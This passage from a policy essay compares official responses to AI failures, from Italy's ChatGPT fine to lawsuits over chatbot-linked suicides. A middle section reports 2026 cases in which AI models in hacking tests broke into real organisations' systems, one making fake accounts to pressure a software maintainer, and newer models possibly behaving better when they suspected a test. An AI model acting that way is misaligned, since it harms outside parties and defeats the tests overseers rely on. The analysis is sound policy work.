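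The leak that started the case therefore accounted for €320,000, or about 2% of the fine. Even that amount was for failing to notify the right authority. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish regulator within three days and assumed that regulator would tell the others. The leak may have exposed the data of about one in 4,100 of ChatGPT's monthly users in Italy.

The Tribunale di Roma, which heard OpenAI's challenge, suspended payment of the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for anything that affects several countries. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, nine months before the Garante issued the fine. The judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to the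 Irish regulator at that point. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and OpenAI had not asked her to rule on the 2023 restriction.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) assumes that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any recognized base in Ireland. If that is right, no European regulator may be able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled Italian order was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind.

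The emergency order, issued ten days after a widely reported bug, changed how ChatGPT worked in Italy within a month. The fine was based on a 19-month investigation and counts of the people affected, and has so far cost OpenAI only its legal fees and the price of a bank guarantee. The judgment leaves the power to issue emergency orders largely intact, because a national regulator can still take urgent provisional measures against a company based elsewhere in the EU.

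### Deaths and delusions among chatbot users

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Texas's attorney general began investigating the company that December. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. News reports also described adults whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots.

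On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, but did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The orders were a sensible first step because the agency had read about a few terrible cases, and the companies had the data that could show how typical those cases were.

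California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. The law's sponsor, state senator Steve Padilla, explicitly linked it to the Florida boy's death. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will also need the number of users to calculate a referral rate. A similar law took effect in New York in November 2025.

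States then began to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI's maker as the first by a state over an AI chatbot. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to its attorney general's office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

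Florida relies mainly on its law against deceptive and unfair business practices. The privacy group EPIC notes that the state also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance and a breach of OpenAI's duty of care. These claims need different evidence. Florida can show deception by comparing what OpenAI told parents with what it knew, and a few internal documents might be enough. Knowing how many of ChatGPT's millions of users are harmed would help the state show that the product is a danger to the public.

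The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. That figure is relevant to whether OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's reliability, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot encourages suicide. The complaint also quotes bizarre answers from a review of 47,000 conversations. Even if such answers were very rare, that many conversations would probably include a few.

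On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) that they too rely on consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

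The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. These demands go well beyond the failures in the complaints. A chatbot's flattery of a teenager in distress is some evidence that OpenAI releases products too hastily, but weak evidence about a different system that improves itself.

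### What the counts of users in crisis can show

The best-known estimate of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis comes from OpenAI. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages equal roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

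Those numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. Suppose U people use a chatbot, a share p₁ of them have a crisis, and a share p₀ of the same people would have had one without it. The chatbot's net effect is then

U(p₁ − p₀)

OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of p₁, the rate of crises among people who use the chatbot, but not of p₀, the rate among the same people if they didn't use it. The chatbot causes crises on balance if p₁ is higher than p₀, and prevents them if it is lower. People who are already desperate may also turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at 3 a.m., which would produce many worrying conversations even if every answer were helpful.

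General population surveys don't settle p₀ either. In the 2023 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each was at risk for about five and a half weeks, 0.15% of adults would be at risk in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. If each was at risk for only one week, it would be about 0.03%. The comparison is also inexact because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone in crisis tells a chatbot.

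The estimate of p₁ is uncertain too, because OpenAI has to detect rare conversations automatically. If its method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those false alarms would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The method may also miss people who hide their distress.

The deaths in the lawsuits raise a similar problem. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before. The fact that a person used ChatGPT and then died is therefore, alone, almost no evidence that it contributed.

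The conversations are much better evidence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, the authorities or friends. If a transcript shows the chatbot doing that to a suicidal teenager, the safeguards failed, whatever happened in the other 800 million accounts. A court can decide whether OpenAI should have prevented such an answer, and whether parents who read the company's safety claims would have expected one, even if it cannot say whether that teenager would have lived without the chatbot.

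For regulation, the most useful rate is how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in crisis. OpenAI reported in the same 2025 post that an updated model responded acceptably in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. If it were a tenth as high, or 0.9%, nearly 11,000 of the 1.2 million users in crisis each week would still get a bad response. The dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI would be consistent with that failure rate or one a hundred times lower.

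OpenAI could measure at least part of its effect on users by giving each new safeguard to a random half of adult users first and comparing how many in each half later show signs of crisis. This would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than of ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI would have to stop early if one group did clearly worse. But the comparison would be between two known groups rather than with an unknown p₀.

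OpenAI responded to the eight suits by citing its protections for children, which include parental controls, reminders to take a break and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

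These base rates describe typical users, but the lawsuits are about unusual ones. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day with ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager can also use it for homework in the afternoon and confide in it at night. To answer the states, OpenAI would need to publish how many young people use ChatGPT for hours at a time and how it responds to them.

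OpenAI has a stronger argument for rules that cover all chatbots. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. As with false citations, the most widely used tool can appear most often in a list of failures even if it is no worse than its competitors.

### AI agents in other people's systems

AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to find out how dangerous the models would be if people misused them. They often run these tests without the safeguards in the public versions. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that models had entered real computer systems during such tests.

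OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), as did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own on September 9.

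The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the company's Claude Mythos 5 model internet access, whereas Anthropic's own cases began with a misconfiguration. The model took a series of unauthorized actions, including trying to get harmful code into a real software project. The institute found that no harm resulted.

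The two sets of cases point to different faults. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that its models had been falsely told they were in a simulation without internet access. It still judged their behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. In the institute's case, however, the model created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained the software, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's case suggests that better test environments would not solve the problem, since nobody had connected that model to the internet by mistake. A regulator who read only about Anthropic's four cases might conclude the opposite.

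Anthropic also reported how many transcripts it searched, which gives a rough denominator for the four cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test. That search missed the fourth case, so Anthropic widened it to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Four cases are about one in 35,000 of the first group and one in 120 million of the second.

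Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack a real system when it gets the chance. The denominator for that rate should include only tests in which a model could reach a real system and had some reason to break into it. If there were 40 such tests, the models attacked in 10% of them, but if there were 40,000, they attacked in only 0.01%. The 481 million transcripts mainly show that Anthropic looked widely.

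The UK institute got closer to the right rate by rerunning its scenario many times, though the rate it measured applies only to that scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test. A software failure is much easier to replay than a car crash or a lawyer's careless mistake.

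The disclosures between July and September show that models from at least four companies could fail in this way, so officials had better grounds for generalizing than after one company's incident. They do not show that such incidents suddenly became more common. The detection rate almost certainly rose that summer, because Anthropic urged other companies to carry out similar reviews, and companies that search old transcripts will find old incidents.

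Officials and companies responded in several ways, and the evidence that the incidents caused these responses varies.

| Response | Date | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen US states demand answers from OpenAI | After the July breach | Stated by the states |
| Anthropic tightens security and agrees to an outside investigation | August and September | Stated by Anthropic |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 29 | Suggested only by the timing |
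| European Commission questions Anthropic and OpenAI | By mid-October | Reported subject of the questions |
| Commission plans formal investigations of both | Reported on December 4 | Drawn by press reports |

The states' response is the most direct. Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites the breach at the AI company Hugging Face as the reason for the coalition's demand. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, while OpenAI says the models escaped from a test. Failing to contain an experiment is a different mistake from launching a dangerous product, and a rule against dangerous launches would not prevent it.

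Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, also lists a temporary halt in training among the consequences.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. On December 4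 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

An investigation is a reasonable response even to a handful of cases. It restricts nobody while it runs, and the Commission can demand figures the companies have not published, such as the number of tests in which a model could reach a real system. But the reported plan covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed their incidents, and not Meta or Google, whose models had also entered outside systems. California punished Cruise partly for hiding what its car had done. If regulators are also hardest on companies that search their own records and publish the results, other companies will have less reason to search theirs.

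The White House accord is harder to connect to the incidents. Companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its fourth case. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The list includes all four companies whose models had entered outside systems, but also Nvidia and SpaceX, so it may just be a list of large AI companies. Negotiations could also easily have begun before July.

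Whatever prompted them, outside auditors would address a weakness that the incidents exposed. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases, and an outsider cannot check such a count without access to the transcripts. Awkwardly, the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

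## What past responses predict about the next AI incident

Italy restricted ChatGPT ten days after a software bug, while AI agents that broke into other companies' systems led mainly to questions and a voluntary agreement. Scholars have tried for decades to explain why some failures produce new rules much faster than others, mostly by studying oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The AI incidents are a small test of their theories.

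### Theories of policy after disasters

An availability cascade begins when a vivid event leads some people to voice a fear. Others who know little about the risk adopt the fear because so many people seem to share it, and some who doubt it keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As people repeat the fear, it becomes easier to recall and seems more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, named this process and argued that activists, companies and politicians often start it on purpose. Newspapers speed it up because those that hold back a frightening story lose readers to rivals that print it.

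If Kuran and Sunstein are right, we should expect governments to spend heavily on some small risks and neglect larger ones. They cite estimates that some American safety rules cost about $100,000 per life saved and others well over $10 million. Their main example is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls that set off a national fear of abandoned dumps. By their account, scientists later found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded.

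In 2023, judges copied one another's AI orders, which fits what Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade, one that stays within a single group. But the orders soon stopped spreading, and after nine months only about 2% of federal trial judges had signed one. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, so a rule that results from one is not necessarily bad.

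In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people feeling strong emotion may ignore a probability they know, whereas people misled by availability get the probability wrong. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may simply dislike risk, but they are neglecting probability if they would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss. Sunstein predicts that public demand for new law will depend on how frightening a failure is, with too little regard for how likely it is. He expects the effect to shrink when people can see what they must give up for a precaution. In one study he cites, frequent flyers were willing to give up less money and time than other people to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

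School shootings are a hard case for any theory that links fear to new law, because they capture attention but seldom change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) discusses them in a review of "focusing events", which the political scientist Thomas Birkland, a co-author, defines as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But research covered in the review suggests that openings for change tend to come from repeated experience with the same problem rather than from single events. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone learned from the event, since many such laws just put more money into existing programs.

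The belief that crises cause regulation rests partly on selected cases. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say in *Recalibrating risk* that they studied crises after which rules typically did change, to learn how the change happened. They name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, and the 1990 program against acid rain as a major change without a crisis. Katrina did produce what Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, calls policy regret, the feeling that officials should have seen the danger and acted. The levees had been built for "standard" hurricanes, but regret over this was evidently not enough on its own to change regulation significantly.

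Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese worry about the rules that follow disasters. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, they argue that politicians blame regulation first, act on incomplete facts and revive favored proposals that had lacked support. They also point out that disasters can happen even when regulation works perfectly. A system with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years, so one disaster is weak evidence that anyone set the acceptable risk too high.

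Quick laws are not always careless, however. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The disaster hastened an existing drug bill, which Congress passed the next year. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that lawmakers had settled most of their disagreements before the deaths, and that the act was still the basis of American drug regulation more than 40 years later.

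### Whether a "warning shot" would produce good rules

Some people who fear advanced AI expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a serious incident that falls short of catastrophe. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had been waiting for a "Three Mile Island for AI". When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, several experts thought this might be it.

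The results so far suggest that one event is rarely enough to prompt regulation. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure within a day or so, but the White House accord that followed in September is voluntary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not prompt regulation on its own. He saw it as one of several warnings, including the April release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. His view matches the finding about repeated experience.

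The American government showed in June that it could move fast. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government imposed export controls on both models. It lifted them two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

Several essays give reasons to doubt that a worse incident would help. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* suggests that when one AI company's agent hacked another company, the public saw it as the industry's own problem, and that they might have seen it differently if the victim had been a hospital or an airport. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster can warn people only if they already understand what it would mean. An incident could even speed up development. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines AI companies responding to an AI-designed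 plague by demanding freedom to build better defenses, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to join a space race. *Warning shots*, however, holds that governments may act without a catastrophe, because concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses could add to it.

These arguments have little data behind them, though the nuclear comparison gives the first group some support. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but states agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders, and an international agency already had experts ready to draft the texts.

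Even when new rules follow, it is hard to tell whether they work. Abraham and colleagues compared reported self-driving incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. They had expected nine to raise risk and eight to lower it. The change went the other way in eight of the 17 cases, about as many as would be expected by chance.

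### Ten responses compared

Each row of the table shows one body's response. Response times start at the event or, if the event was hidden at first, when it became public.

| Episode | Time to response | Who acted | Evidence given | Breadth | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations in *Mata*, 2023 | 3 days | Judge Starr | A general statement that AI invents material | All filings in one courtroom | His district adopted a disclosure rule |
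| Waymo cars in freeway closures, 2026 | 6 days | California DMV | Repeated incidents after earlier fixes | One company's driverless cars, on freeways only | Waymo recalled its fleet; the DMV wants proof of a fix |
| Death in Tempe, 2018 | 8 days | Arizona's governor | One crash | One company's tests in the state | Federal findings after 20 months |
| ChatGPT data leak, 2023 | 10 days | President of Italy's Garante | Four legal findings | One service in Italy | Access returned within a month; a court annulled the later fine |
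| Cruise dragging, 2023 | 22 days | California DMV | One crash and a misleading account of it | One company's driverless cars | Cruise admitted filing a false report |
| AI agents' break-ins, 2026 | Up to 12 weeks | European Commission | The companies' disclosures | Questions to two companies | Formal investigations reportedly planned |
| Fake citations in *Mata*, 2023 | 173 days | State Bar of California | General warnings | All lawyers in the state | Updated in 2026 |
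| Chatbots and a teenager's suicide, 2024 | About a year | California's legislature | The boy's death, cited by the sponsor | All companion chatbots in the state | Yearly crisis-referral counts due from July 2027 |
| Ruling on Horizon's bugs, 2019 | Over a year | Court of Appeal | Failures to investigate and disclose | 39 convictions | Parliament quashed hundreds more; the presumption remains |
| Faked evidence, no single event | No rule after 3 years | Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules | A survey of judges | None | The project may end |

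### Four predictions tested

The table suggests four predictions about future responses. Because they are based on these same episodes, agreement with the episodes can't properly confirm them, though a mismatch would still show that a prediction is wrong.

Some officials who can act alone will probably respond within days, while committees will probably take years. The five fastest responses, at 3 to 22 days, each came from a judge, a governor or an agency that didn't need anyone else's approval. But many officials with that power are slow or do nothing. Texas's attorney general took about two months to start investigating Character.AI after the first lawsuit over a suicide, and most federal trial judges issued no AI order in the months after *Mata*. When so many people could issue an order, at least one is very likely to do so quickly. If each of 1,600 judges independently had a 0.2% chance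 of issuing an order in the first week, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.998^1600, or about 96%.

Committees can act quickly, and they take years mainly when they make binding national rules. California's State Bar acted in less than six months. The federal courts' AI task force sent out guidance in the same month that two judges withdrew faulty decisions, probably because, like Congress in 1938, it already had something nearly ready.

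**Visible features.** One prediction is that officials will target whatever made the failure memorable. Starr reworded his draft after *Mata* to stop lawyers from checking ChatGPT with ChatGPT, and California took Waymo off the roads where its cars had been filmed. Italy is a clear counterexample, since none of the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT's return concerned the leak. They addressed concerns the regulator already had, such as children's access, which had helped lead it to restrict another chatbot eight weeks earlier. The eight states suing OpenAI over harm to users also want limits on self-improving AI. Carrigan and Coglianese's point about pet projects explains both cases better. But predicting that officials will address either the visible failure or something they already cared about is of little use, because almost any response would fit.

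Whether a body checks how often AI failures happen seems to depend more on research staff and time than on consultation. The evidence committee, which has a research arm and a duty to consult, surveyed judges before deciding. The UK AI Security Institute has no duty to consult the public, but it reran its agent test many times. The Garante counted ChatGPT's Italian users once it had 19 months to investigate. California's State Bar consulted widely on its 2026 proposal but still relied on examples. Research staff and time are not sufficient, though. The federal courts have access to the same researchers as the evidence committee but have not sampled filings for false citations.

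Hiding a failure will probably bring a harsher response than the failure itself. Castel and Elrod both wrote that candor would have helped the lawyers before them, and California punished Cruise partly for its account of the crash. But concealment predicts the reasons officials give better than it predicts the size of the penalty. Hersh gave misleading answers and still paid far less than Oregon's tariff would have required. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate two companies even though they disclosed their agents' break-ins.

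The table has only ten rows, and they are not independent, since two concern *Mata* and two concern the same California agency. Even if a prediction had held in ten independent cases, its failure rate in future cases could be as high as about a quarter, at 95% confidence. These episodes are also known largely because somebody responded to them. An AI failure that no official noticed would be missing from the table, so the table makes institutions look quicker and more active than they are.

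### Severity and blame as a rival explanation

Officials may be responding to how severe a harm is, whether it can be undone and who is to blame, rather than misjudging how often such harms occur. A single case can show all three. To stop Uber's cars during the investigation, Arizona's governor did not need to believe that they killed people often. Most of the official reasons in the table fit this explanation because they describe a fault or a breach of duty, not how often failures occur.

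An incident's severity doesn't explain well how quickly courts and regulators responded. The fastest response followed a case that ended in a $5,000 penalty, while people wrongly convicted on Horizon's evidence waited more than a year after the 2019 ruling for the first large group of appeals to succeed. Severity explains somewhat better what measures they took. A death and a serious injury led to suspensions, while fake citations led mostly to certificate requirements. Italy is again an exception, because it restricted ChatGPT after a leak that injured nobody.

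The table can't settle the matter because it does not record how often officials believed such failures happen. Researchers could settle it with an experiment in which they describe the same incident to three groups of officials. They would tell one group that such failures happen once in 100 uses, tell another once in 100,000, and give the third no rate. Each official would choose a response, and those in the third group would also estimate the rate.

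If availability is the problem, the third group should overestimate the rate, and officials who learn that it is low should choose milder measures. If officials neglect probability, the first two groups should choose similar measures despite a thousandfold difference in risk. If officials weigh severity and frequency sensibly, they should estimate the rate roughly correctly and choose stricter measures when it is higher. Rachlinski and Wistrich used a similar design in their taxi experiments, but they gave every judge the same accident rates.

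### A hypothetical incident in 2027

Suppose a newspaper reports on March 1, 2027, that a law firm's AI agent filed motions in 60 federal cases over one weekend. No lawyer read the motions, and 12 of them quote testimony that no witness gave. One judge relied on the false testimony and let a bank foreclose on a family's home. The firm first tells the court that the agent filed only five motions, but its own records later show all 60.

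| Prediction | Date | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| At least one federal judge issues an order about AI agents | March 15, 2027 | No judge has done so |
| Under 5% of federal district and magistrate judges have issued one | December 1, 2027 | 80 or more have |
| At most one of the first ten orders gives an error rate for agents' filings | December 1, 2027 | Two or more do |
| A judge who sanctions the firm gives its false account as a reason for a harsher penalty | March 1, 2028 | The sanction order doesn't, or no judge has sanctioned the firm |
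| The first error rate from a random sample of filings comes from a body with research staff | March 1, 2029 | Anyone else publishes one first |
| No national court rule about AI agents has taken effect | November 30, 2029 | One has |

The 5% limit allows for a stronger reaction than the one after *Mata*, when about 2% of these judges acted within nine months. This prediction is the most likely of the six to be wrong, because many more judges have since adopted AI requirements and could add a sentence about agents in a few minutes. The fifth prediction can't be tested unless someone takes a sample. The table omits the prediction about visible features because it failed.

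Comparing the incident with a similar one that didn't involve a foreclosure could also help test the rival explanation, that judges respond to the severity of the harm. If judges were just as strict when nobody had lost a home, severity would explain less than supporters of that explanation think.

### Getting better evidence before the next response

Many duties to report incidents are weak, even though incident reports are the obvious place to start. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in operation on reporting serious incidents, 19 of which set no consequence for failing to report. Some countries rely on duties written for other fields, so even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

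*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that incident collections built on different definitions capture different events. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks into another company's computers to steal test answers might not meet the act's definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about how far the act's reporting duty reaches. After the 2026 break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports were not enough and called for mandatory ones, along with a power to investigate.

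Even with more incident reports, regulators couldn't calculate a rate unless companies also reported usage. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses OECD data to count about 20 AI incidents a month in 2018, and its middle scenario reaches about 1,000 a month by 2030. If AI use also grew fiftyfold over that period, the risk per use would be unchanged. The usage figures have to count situations in which the failure could occur, such as the freeway closures that Waymo's cars encounter or the tests in which an agent could reach a real system.

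Companies will report more incidents if reporting doesn't leave them worse off than staying silent. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. A regulator could instead keep penalties but reduce them for prompt reports and raise them for hidden failures, as judges already say they do with lawyers.

Courts can audit a random sample of filings without anyone's cooperation. An audit would show how common false citations are and how many of them courts normally miss. Even a rough detection rate would make the existing databases far more useful. Suppose a sample contains 20 filings with invented cases, and opponents or judges had already noticed two of them. The detection rate is then about 10%, which means there are roughly ten real cases for each recorded one. With only 20 bad filings, the true rate could be between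 about 1% and 32%, so a court would want a larger sample before relying on the figure.

Emergency rules should also expire. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress responds to financial crises by expanding regulation with little attention to the consequences. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), she proposes giving such laws an expiry date and an automatic review. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* adds that laws passed in a crisis are hard to change, although the markets they govern keep developing. The same reasoning applies to a standing order written for the chatbots of 2023.

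When a rule is due to expire, officials may drop it even if it is good, because the failure behind it no longer frightens anyone. Sunstein notes that more people carry insurance right after an earthquake and that the share then declines steadily as memories fade, although the next earthquake is no less likely. A judge could guard against this by setting in advance the figure that would keep the rule in force. For example, a rule requiring AI certificates could lapse after a year unless an audit found invented cases in more than 1% of filings.

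Someone also has to check a measure's side effects. Kuran and Sunstein describe a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats. Analysts found that the extra fares would push families onto the roads, where more people would die. Kuran and Sunstein want a government office to run such checks whenever public alarm grows, as a "circuit breaker". Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, recommend standing agencies of expert investigators that would identify the causes of a crisis and suggest reforms. The NTSB already does this for car crashes, but its investigation of the death in Tempe took 20 months. An emergency rule would have to last about that long, or come up for renewal at least once, for such findings to influence it.
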